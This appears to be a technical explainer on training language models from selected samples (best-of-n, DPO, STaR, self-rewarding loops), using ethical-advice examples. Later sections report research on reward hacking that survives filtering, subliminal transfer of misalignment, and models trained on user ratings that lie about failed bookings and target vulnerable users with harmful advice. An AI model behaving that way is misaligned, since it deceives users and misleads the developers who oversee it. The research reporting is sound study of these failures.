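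Training also tends to leave the model's answers too spread out. The loss rises steeply if the model gives a very low probability to any response in the training set, but only slightly if it also puts some probability on poor responses outside the set. Sessa and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a summarisation model towards best-of-8. Fine-tuning on only the selected summaries improved the reward ranking of the model's output significantly less than methods that also penalised poor summaries.

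Finally, the loss does not measure how the model answers prompts outside the training set. A model trained on questions about workplace fraud may still be blunt when asked about a classmate who cheats. Generalisation can also help, because a model that learns from easier prompts to ask what the user saw first-hand may do so on the clinic question more often than the old best-of-4 did. The limit applies to a model that fits the selected responses exactly, so a trained model can exceed it on individual prompts.

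### The best response per prompt or the highest scores overall

The responses a developer keeps determine which prompts the model learns from. In Lambert's example, a reward model scores four responses to each of five prompts, and the developer wants five training examples.

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
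| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Choosing the top five overall raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78 and removes prompt 5 from the training set. The imbalance grows with scale. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each of 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, and 60% of the easy answers and 5% of the hard ones meet the quality threshold. The training set then has 6,000 answers to easy prompts and 500 to hard ones, so 92% of its answers are to questions the generator already handled well.

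Scores on different prompts may not be comparable. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the score that such training recovers includes an arbitrary constant, which can differ for every prompt. Scores of 0.7 on the clinic question and 0.6 on the care-home question therefore do not show that the clinic answer is better. Ranking all the responses together may simply favour responses to prompts with high constants.

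For ethical questions, the better default is to keep the best response to each prompt, provided it meets a minimum standard. If no response does, the developer can sample that prompt again or have a person write an answer. A developer who keeps several good responses per prompt can cap their number so that easy prompts don't dominate the training data.

### Plain fine-tuning: RAFT and Llama 2

The simplest training methods use the loss above unchanged. Reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023), repeats sampling, selection and fine-tuning on each new batch of prompts, using the updated model each time. Lambert reports that successful uses of this kind of training have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, often at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

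Repeated fine-tuning on selected answers can make a model lose some abilities, as happened with Llama 2. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, using only selection and fine-tuning up to the fourth. It sampled answers from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers too. Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second. That version improved overall but was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set and reported considerable improvements. For the last version, it applied reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning.

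The answers that Meta's judge scored highest included too few good poems to maintain the model's skill at rhyming, although nobody had selected against rhyme. Training only on ethical dilemmas could weaken other abilities in the same way, which is a good reason to mix in ordinary prompts.

### Training towards the whole best-of-n distribution

Several methods published since 2024 try to match best-of-n more closely than plain fine-tuning does. BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, proceeds roughly as follows:

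1. Take a copy of the model as an anchor, and sample a set of responses to each prompt from it.
2. Sample a response from the model in training, and find what share of the anchor's responses it equals or beats. This share is its quantile.
3. Raise the probability of responses with high quantiles and lower that of responses with low ones, while also fine-tuning on the anchor's best-of-n winners.
4. Every so often, replace the anchor with the current model.

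Step 3 combines two divergences. Fine-tuning on the winners reduces the forward KL divergence, which is large when the model rarely writes answers that best-of-n returns. The quantile update reduces the backward KL divergence, which is large when the model often writes answers that best-of-n rarely returns, such as an evasive answer to the clinic worker. On the summarisation task, weighting the two equally brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures and raised its reward ranking about as much as using the backward divergence alone.

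The moving anchor lets BOND use a small n. Best-of-2 from a model that already matches best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original model, so three perfect steps are equivalent to best-of-8 and ten to best-of-1,024, even though each step compares only two responses. A developer who looks only at n = 2 will underestimate the risk of over-optimization, which depends on this cumulative n.

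Variational best-of-n (Amini and colleagues) minimises the backward divergence alone. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues, 2024) combines fine-tuning on the best response with a comparison between the best and the worst. It uses the fact that n determines how far apart the two should end up. If no two responses tie, moving from the generator to best-of-n changes the log-probability of the best response relative to that of the worst by an average of

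(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The difference is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. Training uses this difference as its target, so the developer does not have to tune the training strength separately.

### Learning from the rejected responses

Plain fine-tuning discards the losing candidates, although they contain information about what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ by minimising

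−log σ( b · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))] )

where p₀ is the original model, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The choice of rejected response matters as much as the choice of preferred response. Pukdee and colleagues analyse pairing the best candidate with either the worst or a random other candidate. They study reward model training, but DPO uses the same pairs. A larger pool of candidates makes the difference within each pair clearer but leaves middling responses out of most comparisons.

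In the clinic example, the pair that teaches most is probably careful against blunt, since both answers look respectable. With a perfect judge, pools of different sizes would produce that pair at these rates:

| Pairing | Pools giving careful against blunt |
|---|---|
| Two candidates | 12% |
| Ten candidates, best against worst | 2% |
| Ten candidates, best against random | 41% |

With ten candidates, the worst response is nearly always evasive, so a model trained to prefer the best response to the worst learns mainly to avoid evasion. Pukdee and colleagues advise using larger pools when preference labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating responses is the main constraint. They also suggest adjusting the generator's distribution so that more responses fall between the two the model most needs to tell apart.

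### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples fresh responses throughout training and learns from poor ones as well as good ones, but in theory it can have the same target as selection. Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n distribution is the exact optimum of a particular reinforcement learning problem. The reward in that problem is essentially the logarithm of a response's quantile, and the penalty for moving away from the generator has strength 1/(n − 1). Under this reward, going from the bottom 1% to the median gains 3.9 points, while going from the median to the very top gains only 0.7. Best-of-n therefore mostly avoids bad answers, which suits sensitive questions.

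*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that RAFT was competitive with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in mathematics, even though it learned only from correct responses, and that much of GRPO's advantage came from dropping prompts on which every response was wrong. In the Reflect-Reasoning experiments by Bell and colleagues, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved results further, but the fine-tuning did not use selected samples, so the gain cannot be compared directly with best-of-n.

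Lambert concludes in a 2026 textbook that training on preferences generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning, but takes more computation, data and time. Lambert also reviews work in which online reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning, and training on the model's own current outputs helped to prevent forgetting. Training on selected responses has some of that benefit in the first round, before the model's outputs have moved away from them. A developer with a few thousand dilemmas and a judge of uncertain quality could reasonably start with selection and fine-tuning, since this takes few resources and people can read every training example.

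### The model's own answers or a stronger model's

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's own answers worked better for safety training than a stronger model's. Imitating a stronger model may therefore not be a good way past the limit of one round, even though the stronger model would probably write more careful answers to the clinic question than the generator does.

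Researchers trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the chosen and rejected answers varied. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Source of the answers | Successful attacks, average of six models |
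|---|---|
| Model's own, best and worst by reward model | 14% |
| Pool from 11 models, best and worst by reward model | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, model's own rejected | 54% |

When the researchers trained on general prompts instead, average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between sources, so those tests would not have revealed a problem.

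The researchers attribute the failure to pairs whose two answers were too easy to tell apart. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss dropped to near zero within a few steps. The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. The researchers could not identify the feature responsible. Matching the average length of the answers lowered the attack rate only from 51% to 49% in a similar set-up that used human-chosen answers, and removing formatting differences or matching relevance did not lower it.

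The result does not show that stronger teachers are worse in general, because DPO pushed the models away from their own answers in every pair with GPT-4o, and plain fine-tuning has no rejected answers to push away from. The first two rows give a fairer comparison, since a reward model chose both answers. There the model's own answers did better for all six models, but by only 2 to 15 points, and a rate measured on 100 requests can be off by up to ten points. On a cruder measure, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the pooled answers did better for five models and tied for the sixth. This may be because the models trained on their own answers declined harmful requests in less formulaic language. The tests also included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they could not detect over-refusal.

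A developer can use a stronger model to judge the generator's answers. The training text then stays close to what the generator already writes, while the selection still benefits from the stronger model's knowledge.

### What a filter lets through

Judges test for particular things, but fine-tuning teaches the whole response. Some calculus shows which features training will strengthen. If a model trained on all of its own samples, with none removed, the first update would on average be zero:

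Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇(Σ p(y)) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity most. Training on a sample makes the model more likely to produce it, but across all the model's samples these changes cancel on average, because the probabilities sum to one. Selection removes some of the samples, so the changes no longer cancel, and the update favours whatever is more common among the accepted responses than among the rejected ones, including features that the judge never considered.

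Suppose that seven of ten answers to the clinic worker recommend reporting the colleague, and that four of those seven also argue that the colleague deserves to be ruined. The other three answers don't argue this. If the judge accepts only the answers that recommend reporting, the share of vengeful answers rises from 40% to 57%. Training on the accepted answers then teaches the model to be more vindictive, even though every verdict in the training set is right.

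### Subliminal learning

The cancellation holds when the generator and the model in training are the same. If another model wrote the responses, training can pass on its traits even when a filter has removed every visible sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. In the basic experiment:

1. A teacher model receives a trait, such as a love of owls, through instructions or fine-tuning.
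2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter deletes any output with the wrong format. According to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, this removed 23% to 38% of the data, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. A student, which is a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, trains on those numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

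With GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to over 60%. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, and filtered code and written reasoning could carry traits as numbers did. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were built on different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation in which, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the teacher's initial parameters moves toward the teacher's current ones when it imitates the teacher's output on any subject.

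Later studies differ on how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized corrections and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. One student model that acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Before training, it named them in 8.9%.

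Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, data, sizes and architectures, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of one small Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than one point. A shared base therefore seems to make transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary.

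Researchers have not settled the mechanism either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it produces the data, so only a very similar network can recover the trait from the output. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the numbers, without their order, preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in a second model family. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural language, which is closer to ethical advice than numbers are.

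Traits can survive several generations of training. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and built chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. The fine-tuned model mentioned owls in 100% of its answers, the first student in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed the trait. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers' outputs passed the filter at high rates, so a typical teacher may pass on less of the trait.

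A model trained on its own samples does not pick up new traits in this way. The risk arises when the generator is a different version of the model, such as one fine-tuned for another purpose, or the same model under special instructions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) finds that the generator determines the direction of the transfer and the data determines its size. Developers therefore need to check the generator's own behaviour as carefully as its selected answers. These checks will miss some faults that nobody thought to test for, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to discover and block transferred traits without specifying them in advance.

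### Correct outcomes that taught the wrong tendency

A filter can also let through a tendency that is visible in the responses. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, and a model can pass it only by writing a special case for the faulty example, which the researchers counted as a hack.

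Azarbal and colleagues sampled solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They then used best-of-10 selection to find honest solutions and filtered out any remaining hacks. A language model did most of the judging, but Azarbal also read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The final set had 146 examples, all with honest code.

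When the researchers trained the model on these examples with the original system prompt, it hacked less on new problems of the same kind. When they removed the prompt before training, it hacked more than it had before any training. The second procedure is a form of context distillation, which developers normally use to make good behaviour permanent. Here it nearly matched the hacking that resulted from ordinary training, with the prompt left in, on examples that were all hacks. (One reader objected to that comparison, since a prompt that asks for hacks gives the model less reason to hack without it.)

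The likely cause is the written reasoning that came before the code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the reasoning discussed a possible workaround for the faulty tests, but the model then wrote the correct program. The filter checked only the program, so training also reinforced reasoning about workarounds.

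The researchers trained other models on the same 146 examples to test whether subliminal learning could explain the result. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more when the prompt was left out of training than when it was included, so at least part of the effect came from the content of the text and did not depend on a shared base model.

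The experiment is small and covers only one type of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Readers suggested testing the explanation directly by training on the code without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They are also almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models hack today. In later work, Azarbal reversed the procedure by generating responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that tolerate it more.

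### Selecting ethical answers by verdict alone

Ethical answers are more vulnerable to this problem than programs are, because much of the response is reasoning and the verdict may be one sentence. Suppose a developer wants varied answers to the clinic question and samples some of them under an instruction to protect the clinic's reputation. A judge accepts every answer that recommends reporting the fraud, and the developer removes the instruction before training. Many accepted answers will discuss bad publicity at length before deciding that the fraud is too serious to hide. If the coding result carries over, the trained model will start to weigh the clinic's reputation without being asked. In a milder case, such as a colleague who backdates a few forms, the same reasoning could lead it to advise keeping quiet.

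Checking the verdicts on the original prompts would not reveal this, since the model would still recommend reporting clear fraud. The judge needs to read the reasons and reject answers that reach the right conclusion for reasons the developer would not want the model to repeat. Any instruction used for sampling should encourage good reasoning, because the answers may still reflect the instruction after the developer deletes it. After training, the developer can test the model on pairs of cases in which good and bad reasons lead to different verdicts, such as a serious fraud that would embarrass the clinic and an equally serious one that would not.

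## Repeating the cycle with expert iteration and STaR

At best, one round of selection and training produces a model whose answers match the selected ones. To go further, a developer can sample from the trained model, select again and train again, which is called expert iteration. The values of n multiply across rounds, as in BOND. If training reproduced the selected answers exactly, three rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-64 from the original generator. With a perfect judge, those three rounds would raise the share of careful answers to the clinic question from 10% to 99.9%.

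The judge's errors also compound with each round. In the earlier example with overrated answers, a fourth round would be equivalent to best-of-256, which returns a good answer only 8% of the time.

### The STaR algorithm

STaR is expert iteration for written reasoning. It needs problems with known answers and about ten worked examples, which go into the prompt to show the model the format. Each round has five steps:

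1. The current model writes reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning towards it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
4. The developer keeps this reasoning too if it ends in the correct answer, but deletes the hint, as if the model had worked unaided.
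5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

Rationalization adds to the training data problems that the model never solves unaided, where the basic loop makes no progress. Step 5 starts from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, so one round affects the next only through the training data.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On commonsense questions with five options, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without rationalization and to 72.5% with it. Fine-tuning on the correct answers without reasoning reached 60.0%. A hint is useful only if the model can work backwards from it, and on school mathematics, rationalization supplied reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems. Accuracy there barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

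The reasoning itself improved somewhat. On commonsense questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, 20 crowd workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the original model's.

### Right verdicts reached by poor reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that this works badly when a model can easily be right by chance. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations raise this to about 30%. The problem is worse for yes-or-no decisions, and they call filtering out bad reasoning in such cases an open problem. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help. It produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and models trained on them performed worse.

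Suppose that 30% of the model's reasoning is sound and always reaches the accepted answer, and that unsound reasoning reaches it with probability g. The earlier formula for a pass-or-fail judge, with t = 1 and f = g, then gives:

| Type of question | g | Sound share of kept reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely numerical answers | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Five options | 20% | 68% |
| Yes or no, guessed at random | 50% | 46% |
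| Yes or no, where unsound reasoning still gives the accepted verdict nine times in ten | 90% | 32% |

The last row is the most realistic for moral verdicts, since models nearly always give the accepted verdict on questions such as whether to report a crime.

More rounds remove lucky guesses but not shortcuts. Suppose 30% of the model's reasoning is sound, 30% ends in one of two verdicts at random, and 40% follows a shortcut, such as treating every broken rule as a reason to report someone. Suppose also that the shortcut always gives the accepted verdict on the training questions. If the model exactly reproduces the mix of reasoning in each training set, one round changes the shares to 35% sound, 18% random and 47% shortcut. After many rounds they approach 43%, 0% and 57%. The model then gets every training question right, but mostly by using the shortcut. The developer will notice only by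 reading the reasoning or by testing cases where the shortcut gives the wrong verdict.

Rationalization makes the problem worse. In arithmetic, few lines of reasoning lead to the correct sum, so giving the model the sum helps it find a valid one. But a model told to conclude "report it" can write a plausible case for reporting, and it could probably argue just as plausibly for silence. Nearly everything passes the filter, and after the developer deletes the hint, the model learns from these examples to argue for a fixed conclusion. A better hint for the clinic question would name something the failed answer left out, such as the risk of retaliation, and leave the verdict open, so that the judge would have to grade the reasons.

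Zelikman and colleagues also suggest using STaR without known answers by sampling many solutions and treating the most common answer as correct. On moral questions this would entrench the model's usual verdict, even where people are evenly divided.

### STAR-S: a self-taught loop for safety rules

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, adapted the loop to teach models to reason about safety rules before they answer. One round works as follows:

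1. The model receives a request together with ten written rules. Five concern safety, such as obeying the law and protecting privacy. The other five concern usefulness, such as being accurate and presenting both sides of a controversy.
2. On the safety prompts, the model's reasoning usually starts with a flawed opening, a passage that the base model wrote for the same request without seeing the rules. The model has to continue from there and correct the mistake.
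3. If the model still fails to refuse a harmful request, the researchers add a hint that the request is harmful and that the opening may contain errors. The model then tries again.
4. A safety classifier called WildGuard checks the responses. The researchers discard any response that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.
5. They fine-tune the base model on the rest, without the rules or hints in the prompt. The flawed openings stay in the examples, but the training loss ignores them, so the model learns only the corrections.

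The trained model generates the data for the next round. Each round used 5,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 1,000 general ones, with one response to each. From the second round on, the researchers also reused the general responses from the first round.

They tested the models on six sets of adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The safety score is the percentage of responses that a different classifier judged harmless. They measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, were:

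| Version | Average safety score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.88 | 12.86% |
| Base model with the rules in its prompt | 84.42 | 12.86% |
| One round of distillation | 81.11 | 11.60% |
| STAR-S after two rounds | 93.56 | 11.63% |

In the distillation version, the researchers trained the model once on responses it had given with the rules in its prompt, then tested it without the rules. STAR-S scored 12 points higher with almost the same rate of over-refusal. It averaged 90.55 on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, compared with 91.04 for the base model.

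The results for a second model, Qwen3-14B, were less favourable. Its safety score rose from 20.83 to 95.81. One of the paper's tables gives 94.15 instead, but this is probably a mistake, because both tables list the same six scores, which average 95.81. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refused, more than doubled from 6.03% to 14.06%. One round of distillation raised it almost as much, to 14.03%.

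### What the gain in STAR-S rests on

Most of the improvement comes from the rules. Putting them in the prompt raised the DeepSeek model's score by 62.5 points without any training. STAR-S added another 9 points and removed the need to include the rules in every prompt.

Scores fell when Wu and colleagues removed the hints, and fell further when they also removed the flawed openings, so both contributed. The usefulness rules mainly limited over-refusal. Without them, the DeepSeek model refused 15.87% of harmless prompts and Qwen3 refused 18.67%, with little change in safety. Scores rose from round to round in every plotted version, so repetition probably helped too.

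The model wrote only one response per prompt, so there were no candidates to choose among. The classifier only removed failures, and the researchers did not test a version without it. STAR-S is therefore good evidence for a loop that adds information through rules, hints and an outside classifier, but weak evidence that a model can improve by selecting from its own unaided answers.

The loop also shares STaR's weakness on binary decisions. The classifier checks whether the model refused, and the hint reveals that it should, so muddled reasoning passes if it ends in a refusal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering is relatively simple and that better selection of reasoning matters for the final result. Such a filter would have almost nothing to check on a question like the clinic worker's, where the model should help and the difficulty lies in weighing considerations.

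The researchers also compared STAR-S with training on responses from three larger models, using the same rules, prompts and filter. The DeepSeek model scored 93.56 with STAR-S, compared with 92.94 with data from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 88.70 with data from GLM-4.5 and 87.37 with data from Kimi-K2-Thinking. The lead over the best of these is less than a point, and STAR-S had an extra round. After one round of distillation from its own responses, the model scored 81.11, 6 to 12 points lower than with the larger models' data, so without the additional steps it learned more from stronger models than from itself. For Qwen3 the difference was small, with scores of 87.39 from its own data and 87.16 to 91.51 from the larger models'.

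These results seem to conflict with *More is Less*, where a model's own answers worked better than a stronger model's, but that study used DPO rather than plain fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the training carried over to other settings. Qwen3's score on a test of safe tool use rose from 41.60 to 70.99, although the training contained only single-turn conversations.

### Loops in which the model is its own judge

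A developer with no outside classifier can let the model judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model scored its own answers by following a grading prompt, then trained with DPO on preference pairs built from those scores. The trained model wrote and judged the answers in the next round. Training improved its judging as well as its answers, though according to the paper, this improvement would probably level off in realistic use.

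Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, kept the judge fixed instead. They used human preferences to train one model both to answer questions and to pick the better of two answers. A frozen copy of this model then compared pairs of answers from the copy being trained. On a standard test of helpfulness, the trained model beat a reference model 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. It could also choose among its own answers by knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

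Freezing the judge prevents drift but also keeps it from being trained to detect new kinds of mistakes. This judge agreed with human preferences only about 68% of the time. The experiment excluded harmlessness data because it conflicts with the helpfulness data, so the results don't show how the method handles sensitive questions.

Other loops use the model's confidence as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a loop that rewards each response with the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training then makes likely responses even more likely. This helps when the model's most common answer is also its best, as is often true in arithmetic. On the clinic question, the most common answer is the blunt one. If each kind of answer counts as a single response, and each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, blunt answers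 rise from 60% to 78% after one round and 94% after two. Careful answers fall from 10% to 2% and then to less than 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues call the general problem a self-confirming loop. When the generator and judge share parameters, they tend to make the same errors, and rewards based on confidence reinforce the model's most confident mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-correction.

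Some biases grow as the cycle repeats. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models' preference for their own outputs increased during self-rewarding training. It also cites an experiment in which political bias intensified over successive rounds even when the researchers kept the model's outputs from losing variety, so monitoring variety alone would not have revealed the growing bias.

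A loop can also stall once the answers the judge selects are barely better than the model's average answer. In tests by Song and colleagues, this difference, called the generation-verification gap, nearly closed within three rounds.

Errors in the judge also do more damage when a loop optimises against them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions. A reversed label marked the agent as wrong when it correctly pointed out missing tax clauses. In a single evaluation, this would have produced one wrong score, but the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions because this improved agreement with the judge.

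The loop's own scores will not show such a decline. They are too high even when the judge is unbiased, because repeated selection favours candidates that scored well by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) recommends scoring the first and latest versions on examples that the loop never used for selection. In its simulations of 19 generations, using 64 such examples removed the bias and reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

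### Selecting by user approval

Companies have an obvious reason to train on user ratings, which they get for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from conversations selected by user ratings. They used language models to simulate users who asked for personal advice, help with bookings or political opinions. In each round, conversations with especially good ratings became positive examples and those with especially bad ratings became negative ones. The researchers mostly used a training method that learns from both, but a variant of expert iteration gave similar results in preliminary tests.

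The starting model had received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage harmful choices, agree with extreme opinions and claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because these replies received approval. Larger models from another family began to behave similarly.

A model can learn such behaviour even when only a few users reward it. When 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with these users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

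In these experiments, having a language model act as a second judge and veto harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings but did not reliably prevent it. With the filter, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to discourage users from booking, which the judge had more trouble detecting. In some other settings, the model learned to give clearly harmful replies even though the filter let through only borderline ones. Adding general safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training set. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer.

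When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Ethical selection requires a judge to read the model's reasons, and the judge may find such justifications convincing.

The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, and some of the scenarios were unrealistic, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen with real people. But the same incentive exists in ethical advice, since a clinic worker who dreads a confrontation may well approve of being told that the billing is none of their business. A developer can still use ratings to find conversations worth examining, and leave the choice of training examples to a judge who doesn't benefit from a comfortable answer.

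### Repeated selection and the loss of variety

Even an honest and consistent judge reduces variety if selection continues long enough. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a judge picks one of n candidates and the next model trains on the winners. The judge picks a candidate with score r with probability proportional to e^r, so the best one usually wins but not always. For a large n, and a model that reproduces its training data exactly, each round changes the probability of a response y to

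new p(y) = p(y) · e^r(y) / (average of e^r over the current model's responses)

After t rounds, each response's original probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(t·r). The researchers point out that reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model gives the same result. For example, ten rounds are equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning with a tenth of the penalty.

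The average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((n − 1)/n) · (variance of e^r) / e^(highest possible r)

The guaranteed gain is therefore large while the responses' scores vary widely and shrinks as the scores converge. In the limit, only the highest-scoring responses remain, in the same relative proportions as in the original model. Two equally good answers could both survive indefinitely only if the judge gave them exactly the same score.

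A judge can change how common a feature is without scoring that feature directly. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues retrained a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and cats. They selected pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, regardless of the kind. Over successive rounds, the proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A judge that rewards clear advice could similarly favour whichever moral view is easier to state clearly.

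### When several moral views are defensible

In the care-home example, a judge that chose one view in 60% of mixed pairs raised that view's share to 89% in ten rounds. The theory implies that the share would eventually reach 100%. A smaller preference would produce the same result more slowly. A slight preference that has little effect in one round can therefore eliminate a reasonable view if nobody intervenes.

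One remedy is to use several judges. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that picks one of two judges at random for each selection, using the first with probability q. If each judge strongly prefers a different group of responses, both groups survive, and the first judge's favourites end up with a share close to q. In an idealised case, the result is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the weighted product of each judge's gain over the outcome that the other judge's preferences alone would produce.

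However, two thoughtful judges may each respect the other's favourite answers, and this weakens the protection. Suppose that when a judge chooses from a large pool, an answer from the other side is k times as likely to win as one from the judge's own side, where k is between 0 and 1. With two kinds of answer, solving the update formula for a stable mixture gives

long-run share of the first judge's view = (q(1 + k) − k) / (1 − k)

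as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If the first judge makes 30% of the selections, the results are:

| k | Long-run share of the first judge's view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At k = 0.5, the minority view disappears even though its judge makes three selections in ten. The majority's judges make most of the selections and keep choosing their own side's answers, which the minority's judge often accepts too. With equal weights, each view keeps a half share for any k below 1.

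Experiments by Falahati and colleagues are consistent with this. They retrained an image model with two judges that preferred different kinds of object and measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all images are of one kind. After training, entropy was 1.098 with equal weights, 0.791 with a 40:60 split, and 0.036 with a 30:70 split, which was about the same as with a single judge. Using more judges with equal weights increased variety further.

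Random alternation between judges is therefore unreliable when views deserve unequal shares. Selecting within each view, as described earlier, is safer because the result doesn't depend on how highly each judge scores the other view's answers. But selection cannot bring back a view that has disappeared from the generator's samples.

### Fresh data and replay

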